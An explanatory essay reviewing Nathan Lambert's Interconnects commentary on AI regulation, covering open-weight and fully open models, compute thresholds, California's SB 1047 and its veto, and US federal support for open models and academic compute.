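# Nathan Lambert's commentary on AI regulation in Interconnects, from SB 1047 to US federal policy

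## What is Interconnects, and what does it mean by an open model?

Interconnects is a newsletter about artificial intelligence that the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert founded and runs. It comes out one to three times a week and mixes reviews of new models, explanations of how developers train them, interviews, and surveys of models that anyone can download. Lambert has published more than 300 posts, according to the newsletter's About page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. Most are technical, but from 2024 onward a smaller number cover SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models; federal AI policy under Presidents Biden and Trump; and proposals to restrict models that their developers release to the public. In these policy posts, Lambert argues that government should protect openly released models and help pay for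 them, a view he came to by building such models.

### Lambert's work and interests

Lambert trained as an electrical engineer. He went to UC Berkeley in 2017 for a doctorate and planned to study microscopic mechanical devices, but switched to AI almost at once, as he recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. In 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts publicly released models. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a widely shared post there on how human feedback shapes a language model. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

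He specialises in post-training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and post-training makes it useful. Lambert (2026) names three methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for instance to a mathematics problem. The name of this third method comes from Tülu 3, a post-training project that Lambert organised at Ai2 in 2024 and for which Ai2 published the data, code and recipes. He also worked on all three generations of Olmo, the language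 models that Ai2 trains from scratch, though he says he contributed only some basic post-training to the first. He concedes that these models were far from the frontier in performance, but values them as research infrastructure.

Lambert published his farewell to Ai2 on 2 June 2026. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, which he describes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) as his new post-training non-profit.

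Lambert has a stake in the debates he covers, because a rule that damaged open research would damage his own line of work. He also knows that work better than most people who comment on it. He co-wrote the comment on the planned AI Action Plan that Ai2 sent to the White House in March 2025. Ai2 (2025) summarised the comment as a call to fund an open ecosystem and to avoid burdensome rules on open-source AI. Lambert disclosed his part in it, and his private conversations with White House staff, in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.* He runs the ATOM Project, a campaign for leading open models built in the United States, and he wants public money for such models. Since June 2026 he has also been a paid adviser to Mercor, which supplies training data made by experts, and to Arcee AI, which trains open-weight models. He says that he invests only in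 index funds and takes no advertising.

### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released that model in July 2024, and it has 405 billion parameters. A fully open model, such as Ai2's Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and training code, so other people can study or repeat the training. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Users send text to the company's service and receive text back, but they never get the weights.

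In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) draws the same lines but calls the fully open kind "open source". He treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models but withholds some. Licences vary too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 comes with an acceptable use policy and requires products to carry the words "Built with Llama". The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calls for a separate agreement with firms that sell access to the model once they pass $20 million in revenue. Lambert remarks that courts have not tested much of this. Full openness is rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found none that came with the data recipe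 required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

The missing data matters because a model's behaviour comes largely from what it was trained on. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the proportions of the training text: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta did not release the text itself. If Llama repeats a false claim, a researcher with the weights can look at what happens inside the model when the claim appears, and can train the model further to see whether the claim goes away. But the researcher cannot search the training text to find out how many documents contained the claim. To show that those documents were the cause, someone would have to delete them, train the model again and compare the two versions. That requires both the data and the training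 code, so no one outside Meta can do it.

Test scores raise the same difficulty. In one experiment, the Llama team added practice questions from two mathematics tests to the final stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model then improved by 24.0% on held-out questions from one of them, a set of school-level word problems called GSM8k, while the 405-billion-parameter model's gain was negligible. Meta says it kept the practice sets of common tests out of the final-stage data for its released models. Outsiders cannot check this, whereas they could check a similar statement about Olmo by searching its training files. In *Interconnects* in 2025, Lambert concluded from this that developers who withhold their training data cannot fully convince others that a model is safe.

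Publishing everything lets outsiders answer such questions, but repeating a large training run takes about as much computing as the original. A project can also be only partly open. For Tülu 3, Lambert's team at Ai2 applied its open post-training recipe to Meta's base model, so outsiders can trace what Ai2 added but not what the model had already learned from Meta's unpublished data.

### The case for openness, and the objection from irreversible release

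Lambert set out his general case for open models in *Why I build open language models*, published in Interconnects on 30 October 2024. Part of his case concerns science and education. AI companies move fast and publish less and less, and he wants academics and regulators to be able to keep up. They can do so only if somebody releases working models and documents each step. A regulator with its own copy of a model can examine it directly instead of relying on the access a company chooses to give.

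Another part of his case concerns power. If good models are free to download, he argues, more of the profit goes to the firms that build products and less to a few platforms, and an organisation with sensitive records can run a model on its own machines without sending the records anywhere. He admits that openness does not give everyone control, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but it lets the public see the decisions those few make. He does not rest his case on Meta, then the largest Western source of open weights, because he thinks it released models to weaken its competitors and could stop at any time.

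In the Harvard lecture two years later, Lambert keeps the core of his argument. He sorts supporters of open models into four camps, motivated by commercial interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom as a value in itself, and puts himself in the scientific one. He adds a national argument, that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem because its developers are so closed. He had put this more bluntly in Interconnects in June 2026, writing that China was positioned to become the global home of AI research within a few years. He also gives a reason that advocates seldom mention, which is that open models were a distinctive career path for someone who had not been an AI insider.

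These arguments call for different degrees of openness. Weights alone are enough for a hospital that wants to keep its records on site or a start-up that wants to avoid depending on a supplier. The scientific argument mostly requires the data and code. Lambert also argues that open AI will be more secure in the way open-source software is. This seems to me the weakest of the arguments when applied to weights. He cites the 2024 discovery of a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool whose code engineers could inspect. Inspecting billions of numerical weights is much harder than reading source code, and the methods are less settled.

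The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot undo it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over their copies, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from a model that runs on the user's own computer. Some are separate from the model, such as Llama Guard 3, which Meta released to screen Llama's inputs and outputs. Whoever runs Llama can leave it off. Developers add other safeguards in post-training by teaching the model to refuse some requests, but further training with the same methods can weaken or erase those refusals. Users of Llama 3.1 405B don't even need to retrain it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta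 built its safety measures into the model during post-training, and Meta also published the base version from before that stage. Every copy still reflects Meta's choices about the training text, from which it tried to filter some unsafe material.

Lambert replied in 2024 that many of the feared harms, including disinformation, phishing and help with biological weapons, "have been disproven". That was too strong. A reader who broadly agreed with him objected under the post that the paper he cited showed only that existing work was insufficient to establish the risks, and added that people would keep finding new uses for released models for years. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) is more careful, and describes an early paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues as showing that text models increased documented risks very marginally. That increase is rightly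 measured against what a wrongdoer could already do without the open model, but the result holds only for the models of its time. The risk has to be assessed again for stronger models, and by October 2026 Lambert was asking on his podcast whether he had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity.

Irreversibility also affects how much evidence one should want before a release. If a closed release turns out badly, the developer can act on what it learns, but with open weights it can only apply the lesson to the next release. The permanence that worries critics is also part of what users value, since a laboratory with its own copy can repeat an experiment years later, whatever the developer has since decided. The point I find most useful in the exchange came from the reader who corrected Lambert, who argued that with Llama already public, adding a fully open model such as Olmo gives bad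 actors very little but helps researchers enormously. If that is right, the objection applies mainly to releasing the weights of the most capable models, and much of the scientific benefit comes from fully open models that are somewhat less capable.

### Compute thresholds and the 10^26 line

A law on powerful models has to say which models it covers, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. One solution is to count the arithmetic used in training. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

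President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used such a threshold. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most capable general models. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

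The threshold applied equally to open and closed models. Interconnects later described open models above the threshold as "needing pre-release testing" under the order. This overstates section 4.2, which required information but set no conditions on release. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to a letter to Congress printed with The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A Trump order from June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a public release and expressly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

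To see where the 2023 line fell, one can use the standard estimate that *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

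6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

By Meta's own figure, the largest Llama of 2024 used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little under two-fifths of the computation that would have triggered the duty. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N in the estimate counts only the active parameters. Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give a figure about thirty times higher. Two models of nearly equal size can therefore differ greatly in training compute, the measure the order used. Lambert, who had already attacked thresholds in the fight over SB 1047, wrote in 2025 of their "general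 uselessness" as a policy tool.

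## Why did Lambert oppose California's SB 1047?

SB 1047, which prompted Lambert's early attack on thresholds, was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Lambert wrote against it in mid-July, while it was before the Assembly, in the Interconnects article *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. He thought it was "on the wrong side of history" on every question it touched. Rather than go through the bill's clauses, he referred readers to other writers. Only some of his objections fit the clauses well.

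### What the bill required in July 2024

An Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill in June, and Wiener accepted its changes. The revised bill applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The legislature amended the bill again on 3 July, but the definition was the same when the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted it on 19 July. Lambert wrote that the law "would effectively impact every language model", but it would not have covered even Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

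Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance", a standard short of practical certainty, that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information that was already public did not count.

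The developer then had to test the model before release, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Each year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The state Attorney General could sue after a harm or an imminent threat, and could seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million line, the first penalty could reach about $10 million. Courts could also award damages to injured people, and these might be far larger after a critical harm.

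A separate rule assigned responsibility for modified copies. If someone fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the result was a derivative, and the original developer's duties extended to it. Above that figure, the fine-tuner became the developer of a new covered model.

### Liability for derivative models

Lambert singled out this rule as the one that could do real damage. If a company released the weights of a model above the threshold, it would be liable in some way for what other people's versions of the model did. That would make companies even warier of releasing weights.

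The numbers support him. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the standard estimate of training computation puts the fine-tuning line at

3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13 tokens

A fine-tuner would have taken over responsibility only after using about 12 trillion tokens, more than three-quarters of what Meta used to train the model. Changing a model's behaviour takes far less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples make a difference, and put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one sixty-millionth of the 12 trillion. The committee strongly supported the bill but questioned whether a developer could guarantee all the copies fine-tuned with fewer tokens than the 12 trillion, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the figure from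 2027.

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended the earlier Senate version in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, arguing that critics had misread the shutdown duty and that it covered only copies still in the developer's possession. He admitted that the wording was a little ambiguous, and he relied partly on an assurance from Wiener's office. The June amendments clarified this by limiting the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer was not covered. Lambert's essay does not mention shutdown, although open-source developers constantly complained about it.

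On derivatives, Alexander reasoned that a developer who had shown that its model was too weak to help build a weapon could safely release it, because outsiders could change the model's character but not its basic intelligence. The one exception he allowed was if somebody spent tens of millions of dollars on further training, which he thought the law should address explicitly.

This works for a model that lacks the dangerous ability, but not for one that has merely learned to refuse, because fine-tuning can remove the refusal. The journalist Timothy B. Lee considered the second case in late July, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. He concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping such a model closed. Lee could not tell whether a court would let Meta count the benefit to defenders if a future Llama helped somebody carry out a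 $500 million cyberattack but helped defenders even more. He expected Meta's lawyers to advise against taking the chance.

Alexander accepted that the law would eventually keep the most dangerous models closed, and thought this was good. Lambert and the bill's defenders therefore disagreed more about how dangerous the next models would be than about what the rule would do. Lambert was right that the bill created an incentive to keep models closed, but whether that was bad depended on models that nobody had yet built.

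Lambert thought developers should be held responsible only for known harms that come from the model itself, and that other rules should cover the systems that deploy it. This works when a company runs a chatbot, because the state can find and sue the company. It leaves a gap when someone downloads a capable model, removes its refusals and uses it at home, because only the attacker can then be held responsible.

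### Thresholds that developers can get around

Lambert thought the $100 million condition made the threshold "much more reasonable", but he still expected developers to get around it. He wrote in Interconnects that if the law discouraged large training runs, he would use more computation for inference (running the finished model), train several specialised models and link them together, or find more efficient ways to train. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, was already making leading models smaller.

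He also complained that FLOP are very hard to measure because data centres run well below their theoretical capacity. This objection is weaker, because the bill counted the operations used in training, which the standard estimate gives closely enough. Theoretical capacity mattered only in the bill's separate rules requiring operators of computing clusters to check the identity of customers using enough computation to train a covered model.

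Lee argued that ever more powerful models would escape the law, because computing gets cheaper every year and regulators could not lower the $100 million figure. He thought developers might never need to spend that much, which would please supporters of open weights but ought to worry anyone who feared powerful models. The Senate version was meant to prevent this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener dropped that clause after heavy criticism. Alexander had defended it, though he acknowledged that the bill did not name the tests for judging whether a model performed that well.

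Lambert's point about capability is sound, but it is in tension with his point about derivatives. If developers can easily stay below the threshold, the law will prevent few open releases. Both complaints can hold if the law covers firms that need very large training runs and misses firms that have found cheaper methods. In that case, though, the threshold argument supports looking for a better trigger but doesn't justify leaving the largest models unregulated.

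### Rules on models and rules on systems

Open developers release only models, whereas a product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines a core model with many others. Lambert argued that a law regulating "the model" therefore affects open developers directly, while a company selling a system can define which parts count as the model to suit itself. He added that most harm from language models so far had probably come through closed systems, but he gave no figures.

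This loophole was narrower than Lambert suggested. The June text defined an "artificial intelligence model" broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It also treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided the bill by adding filters and tools to a covered model. It might have avoided it by linking several models that each fell below the threshold, but the Attorney General could have used the broad definition to argue otherwise.

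The burden would still have been unequal, because open and closed developers would have had the same duty over derivatives, but open developers could not control their users. The remaining part of the models-versus-systems argument therefore largely repeats the argument about derivatives.

Lambert mentioned the common complaint that small firms could not afford to comply, but he gave more weight to derivative liability. The complaint about compliance costs is the weaker objection, because only developers spending over $100 million on computing for one model would have had to comply, and Alexander estimated that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of such a model.

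### China and the bill's prospects

Lambert argued that anything slowing open development in the United States would greatly favour China. He noted that Chinese developers were already releasing open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and 01.AI's Yi, and predicted that people would always turn to some open option even if it was not the best. He considered losing the open ecosystem through self-defeating regulation a bigger danger than Chinese infiltration of national laboratories.

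However, Lambert himself said that the open models people needed were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bill would not have regulated such models. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 240 trillion tokens, roughly fifteen times what Meta used for its largest Llama. For China to gain in the way Lambert feared, American companies would have had to respond to rules on their largest models by releasing fewer small ones too, and he did not explain why they would. Lee's forecast in Understanding AI was narrower. He expected the strong models to be closed and the open ones to be much weaker.

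Lambert had discussed the bill in June with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, in the Interconnects interview *Interviewing Dean Ball on AI policy*. Ball described Wiener as a very powerful figure whose colleagues might vote for his bill because they needed his help with something else. He guessed that many senators had barely looked at it and expected the same in the Assembly. But he pointed out that California's governor sometimes vetoes bills the legislature has passed unanimously, and said the governor was often expected to be "a little bit the adult in the room".

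Wider political support for open weights encouraged Lambert. The Federal Trade Commission, leading academics, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and China all favoured them. J.D. Vance, whom Donald Trump had just chosen as his running mate, had called open source the solution to political bias in AI. Lambert wrote that he was more optimistic about truly open AI than at any time since ChatGPT's release, though he noted that Vance's remark did not commit anyone to a policy.

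### What he would regulate instead

People who attack every proposal, Lambert conceded, get asked what they would regulate. He started from a short list by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and gave his own in Interconnects:

- Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual deepfakes, with action on models, training data and the platforms that spread the images.
- Provenance of human work. Ng wanted watermarks to identify generated content. Lambert expected far too much of it for that, and preferred to mark what people had made.
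- Privacy, with duties to store personal data safely and delete it on request.
- Access to the leading models for researchers studying new risks, without leaving the AI companies to decide who gets it.

A reader asked under the post how these rules could work with open weights. Someone who runs a model privately can generate a deepfake or leave off a watermark, and no company can stop them. The reader wondered whether Lambert meant to enforce the rules only against end users.

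The objection is strongest for privacy. If a model has memorised someone's address, a deletion order cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded, so the law would have to regulate the data before training. The objection is weaker for deepfakes, because the state can still pursue the person who makes them and the platform that hosts them. It mostly does not apply to Lambert's watermarking idea, since a mark on human work does not depend on anyone's model. Researcher access is unaffected, and is the only item on the list that relates to the weapons and cyberattacks SB 1047 was about. It would help people study those risks without obliging a developer to act on the results.

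### The amendments, the veto and later laws

The legislature softened the bill in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing reasonable assurance. A court would consider, among other things, how a developer's precautions compared with those of others making equally powerful models. The legislature also replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement and removed the Frontier Model Division, though a state agency could still revise the compute thresholds starting in 2027. Critical harm now included only harm that a model caused or "materially" enabled.

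The final text still barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm. It also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in return for access, so Meta could not have used its licence to pass the risk on. The legislature added a $10 million cost condition to the fine-tuning threshold but drafted it badly. On one reading, only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than that counted as fine-tuned derivatives. The legislature can hardly have intended this, since it would have exempted the cheap modifications that caused the dispute.

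Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, an outcome Ball had thought possible. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that Newsom was concerned about which models the bill covered. That concern is closer to Lambert's complaint about thresholds than to his complaint about derivatives. Wiener called the veto "a major missed opportunity for California".

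Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

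Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, whereas SB 1047's maximum would have exceeded $10 million for any covered model, plus damages. For open weights, the difference in duties matters more than the difference in fines. A developer can publish a framework and report the incidents it learns of without controlling downloaded copies of its model, but SB 1047 would have required it to judge before release how others might modify the model.

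## What does he want the federal government to do for open models and academic research?

Lambert's federal proposals mostly aim to increase the supply of good American open models. He thinks the United States produces too few, so its researchers and start-ups build on Chinese ones. In 2025 the most active area of research on reasoning models was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of that work used Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which Interconnects published that August.

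Lambert feared that academics could get plenty of computing power but still lack a fully open model that behaves like the leading ones. Some research cannot be done without such a model. For example, Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, studied how the frequency of names in training text affects what a model knows. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), he credits Olmo's full openness with making the work possible.

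### Who uses whose models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads to the American models' 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, nearly twice Llama's 476 million, and 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on it.

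A download here means any request to the servers that hold a model's files. The count includes bots and automated tests, which fetch small models repeatedly, but a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year counts only once. Small models dominate the totals. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, drew as many downloads as six rival developers combined. But OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models, measures use directly and shows the same shift, with the Chinese share of its open-model traffic rising from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months.

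In the report, Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. This supports Lambert's diagnosis because it suggests users will readily adopt a good American model when there is one.

### Saving the National AI Research Resource

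The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and credits for commercial models, which companies and federal agencies supply. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 under Biden's executive order. Lambert defended it days after Trump's election that November, in the post *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*. He expected it to end on 1 January 2025 because the CREATE AI Act, a bill to fund it for several years, had stalled in committee.

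He thought that losing NAIRR could set academic AI back by months or years. Universities could not expand as fast as companies and were already losing relevance, and a similar programme five years later might come too late. He had used NAIRR credits himself, though he said they provided nowhere near a major amount of compute. He also criticised the programme for largely leaving out the Department of Energy, which has the most experience running very large computers. He wanted the programme to start with language models and move on to large models for weather and the hard sciences later.

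Lambert preferred that the government help universities and non-profits build models themselves, rather than build a "USAGPT". He had heard that the government could find a few billion dollars for AI resources, and he warned that spending this on training would send most of the money to Nvidia and leave the expertise with a few people.

NAIRR outlived his forecast. GovExec (2026) gives January 2026 as the pilot's planned end, and NSF has since made the programme permanent.

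### The AI Action Plan, item by item

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report that advised monitoring the risks of open-weight models rather than restricting them. Lambert found it far more positive than Biden's executive order but less able to set the agenda. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after Ai2 sent the White House the comment he co-wrote. He reviewed the plan in Interconnects the same day and judged that it called for more investment in open models "for the right reasons".

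The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models. Lambert inferred that the government could mostly leave the large companies alone, but that the country would also need to fund organisations with no commercial reason to withhold models.

The plan first recommends a financial market for computing power, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. Lambert explained that a laboratory wanting 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models, often had to commit for two or three years to get a low price. He took the passage as a sign that the White House understood researchers' need for large blocks of compute in one place. That reading is generous, because a spot market might let a university rent 1,000 GPUs for a month, but the university would still have to find the money.

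The plan proposes that NAIRR have more partnerships with technology companies and be run by a "lean and sustainable" operation. Lambert supported expanding the programme but said small allocations to many people would not produce a great open model. He thought the next item, a new national plan for AI research and development, was a logical step. He noted that AI was one of the few fields to escape major cuts in NSF's proposed 2026 budget.

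The last item, which surprised him, is for the NTIA to bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. He expected this to be harder to carry out but welcomed it, since he thought American companies released few open models largely because doing so lacked business value.

He complained mainly that the plan's section on AI science does not mention immigration. He wrote that leading AI conferences could no longer meet only in the United States, because too many authors could not get visas in time.

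### Spreading compute or concentrating it

The NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. If 800 projects shared 10,000 GPUs equally, each would have 12.5. Suppose each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and the task is to train a model like Arcee's Trinity Large, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

With all 10,000 GPUs: 1.3 × 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about 4 days

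With 12.5 GPUs: 1.3 × 10^24 ÷ (12.5 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 8 years

The small project would finish with a model years out of date, and in practice it would run short of memory at the start.

Ai2 estimates that exploratory work, rather than the final run, takes 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that rate, the whole project would take about three weeks on 10,000 GPUs, or seven months on 1,000. This is a strong argument for concentrating compute, but it doesn't prove that a laboratory needs 10,000 GPUs. Lambert wants that many so that a team can work quickly, running many experiments alongside a large training run and producing a family of models in different sizes.

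Most NAIRR projects do not need to train such a model. A dozen GPUs are enough to fine-tune a small model or study how it works internally, and that research is more valuable when a strong, fully open model is available.

### American DeepSeek, ATOM and the consortium

In July 2025, in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Lambert called for a fully open model with the scale and performance of that year's public frontier models within two years. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for compute. Later that month he gave himself about 18 months, which puts the deadline around January 2027. The model would only have to match the frontier models of 2025, not the best ones available by the deadline.

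In August he renamed the campaign the ATOM Project, for American Truly Open Models. The launch text in Interconnects called for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading GPUs devoted to open models. A later version from The ATOM Project calls for multiple laboratories. The launch text describes NAIRR as important but "not enough", and appeals to companies, philanthropies and federal agencies without saying how much each should pay.

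This is a change from November 2024, when Lambert objected that a programme centred on training would enrich Nvidia and concentrate expertise. Publishing the data and code would spread expertise, but much of the money would still go to Nvidia.

By April 2026 he was looking to industry to fund open models. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that companies relying on open models will eventually have to fund them jointly, because the cost of training a relevant model was rising to billions of dollars and developers were becoming less willing to give their best models away. A company might pay a tenth of the cost or, if many joined, a fiftieth, which would be $40 million for a $2 billion model. In return, members might get early access or a say in model sizes.

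Lambert admitted that he instinctively expected the consortium to fail, because training a model takes a single clear focus and a consortium has to answer to many parties. A reader added that the members would have to agree on who governs the project and how they pool intellectual property. The essay gives the federal government no role in the consortium.

### What had arrived by December 2026

The largest federal contribution to fully open models went to Ai2, Lambert's employer at the time. In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia, and presented the award as carrying out the Action Plan. Jon Peddie describes it as a five-year project, so the combined funding comes to about $30 million a year. Lambert's estimate for American DeepSeek works out to between $50 million and $250 million a year.

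The project's cluster came online in May 2026. Ai2 says it puts efficient, shared use ahead of "raw scale". Early results include Molmo 2, whose 8-billion-parameter version beats Ai2's earlier 72-billion-parameter model on key tests of understanding images. That is useful research, but Lambert was aiming for models on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are far larger. R1 has 671 billion parameters.

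NAIRR became a permanent operation on 1 September 2026. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that NSF agreed to pay the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it. This closely matches what the Action Plan asked for, but the money is for management and coordination. The terms in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* exclude direct research and infrastructure purchases, so researchers will still depend on other sources for computing power. In July, NSF also announced $83 million for scientific data systems, including one that will connect to NAIRR (CHTC, 2026).

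Private companies produced the strongest new American models. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and the start-up Reflection introduced its first model, Beam. Lambert judged that these two had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put Ergo at about 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s.

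Muse Spark Open and Ergo are open-weight models whose licences include acceptable use policies and revenue conditions. Meta's conditions also cover its model's outputs, so it is unclear whether others can safely train on them. These releases reduce American dependence on Chinese weights but do not give academics the training data that Lambert considers essential.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Huang stepped down in November 2026. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) called this a major setback for American open models. He thought Nvidia still had a commercial reason to support them, because a market with only a few large customers would leave it exposed if they began making their own chips. But he saw Nvidia's spending on open models as a founder's bet that would "very likely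 dry up" while the company focused on stability.

Lambert also expected open models to lose political protection. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an open letter to Washington, signed by 25 companies, that Huang shared in July. Lambert thought Huang had been willing to use his influence to stop harmful rules, and named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely to replace him in that role.

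The dependence on Nvidia goes well beyond one executive. The company provides just over half of Ai2's award and makes the chips in its cluster. In August 2026 it also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to The Information (2026). Lambert identified part of this risk in April, when he warned that Nvidia might pull back if its models competed with its customers, if its profits fell, or if a model became good enough to keep to itself. Nvidia still announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December, but that was less than three weeks after Huang left, so the release is weak evidence of what later budgets will be.

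### Whether public money can keep up, and whether it should

Lambert thought the federal government could find the low billions of dollars, which might pay for only one leading model if such a model costs billions. He says public projects can instead aim behind the frontier, where better methods make a given level of ability cheaper to reach. In an interview with Turing Post, he called open models "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", and they can fill that role while trailing the best closed systems.

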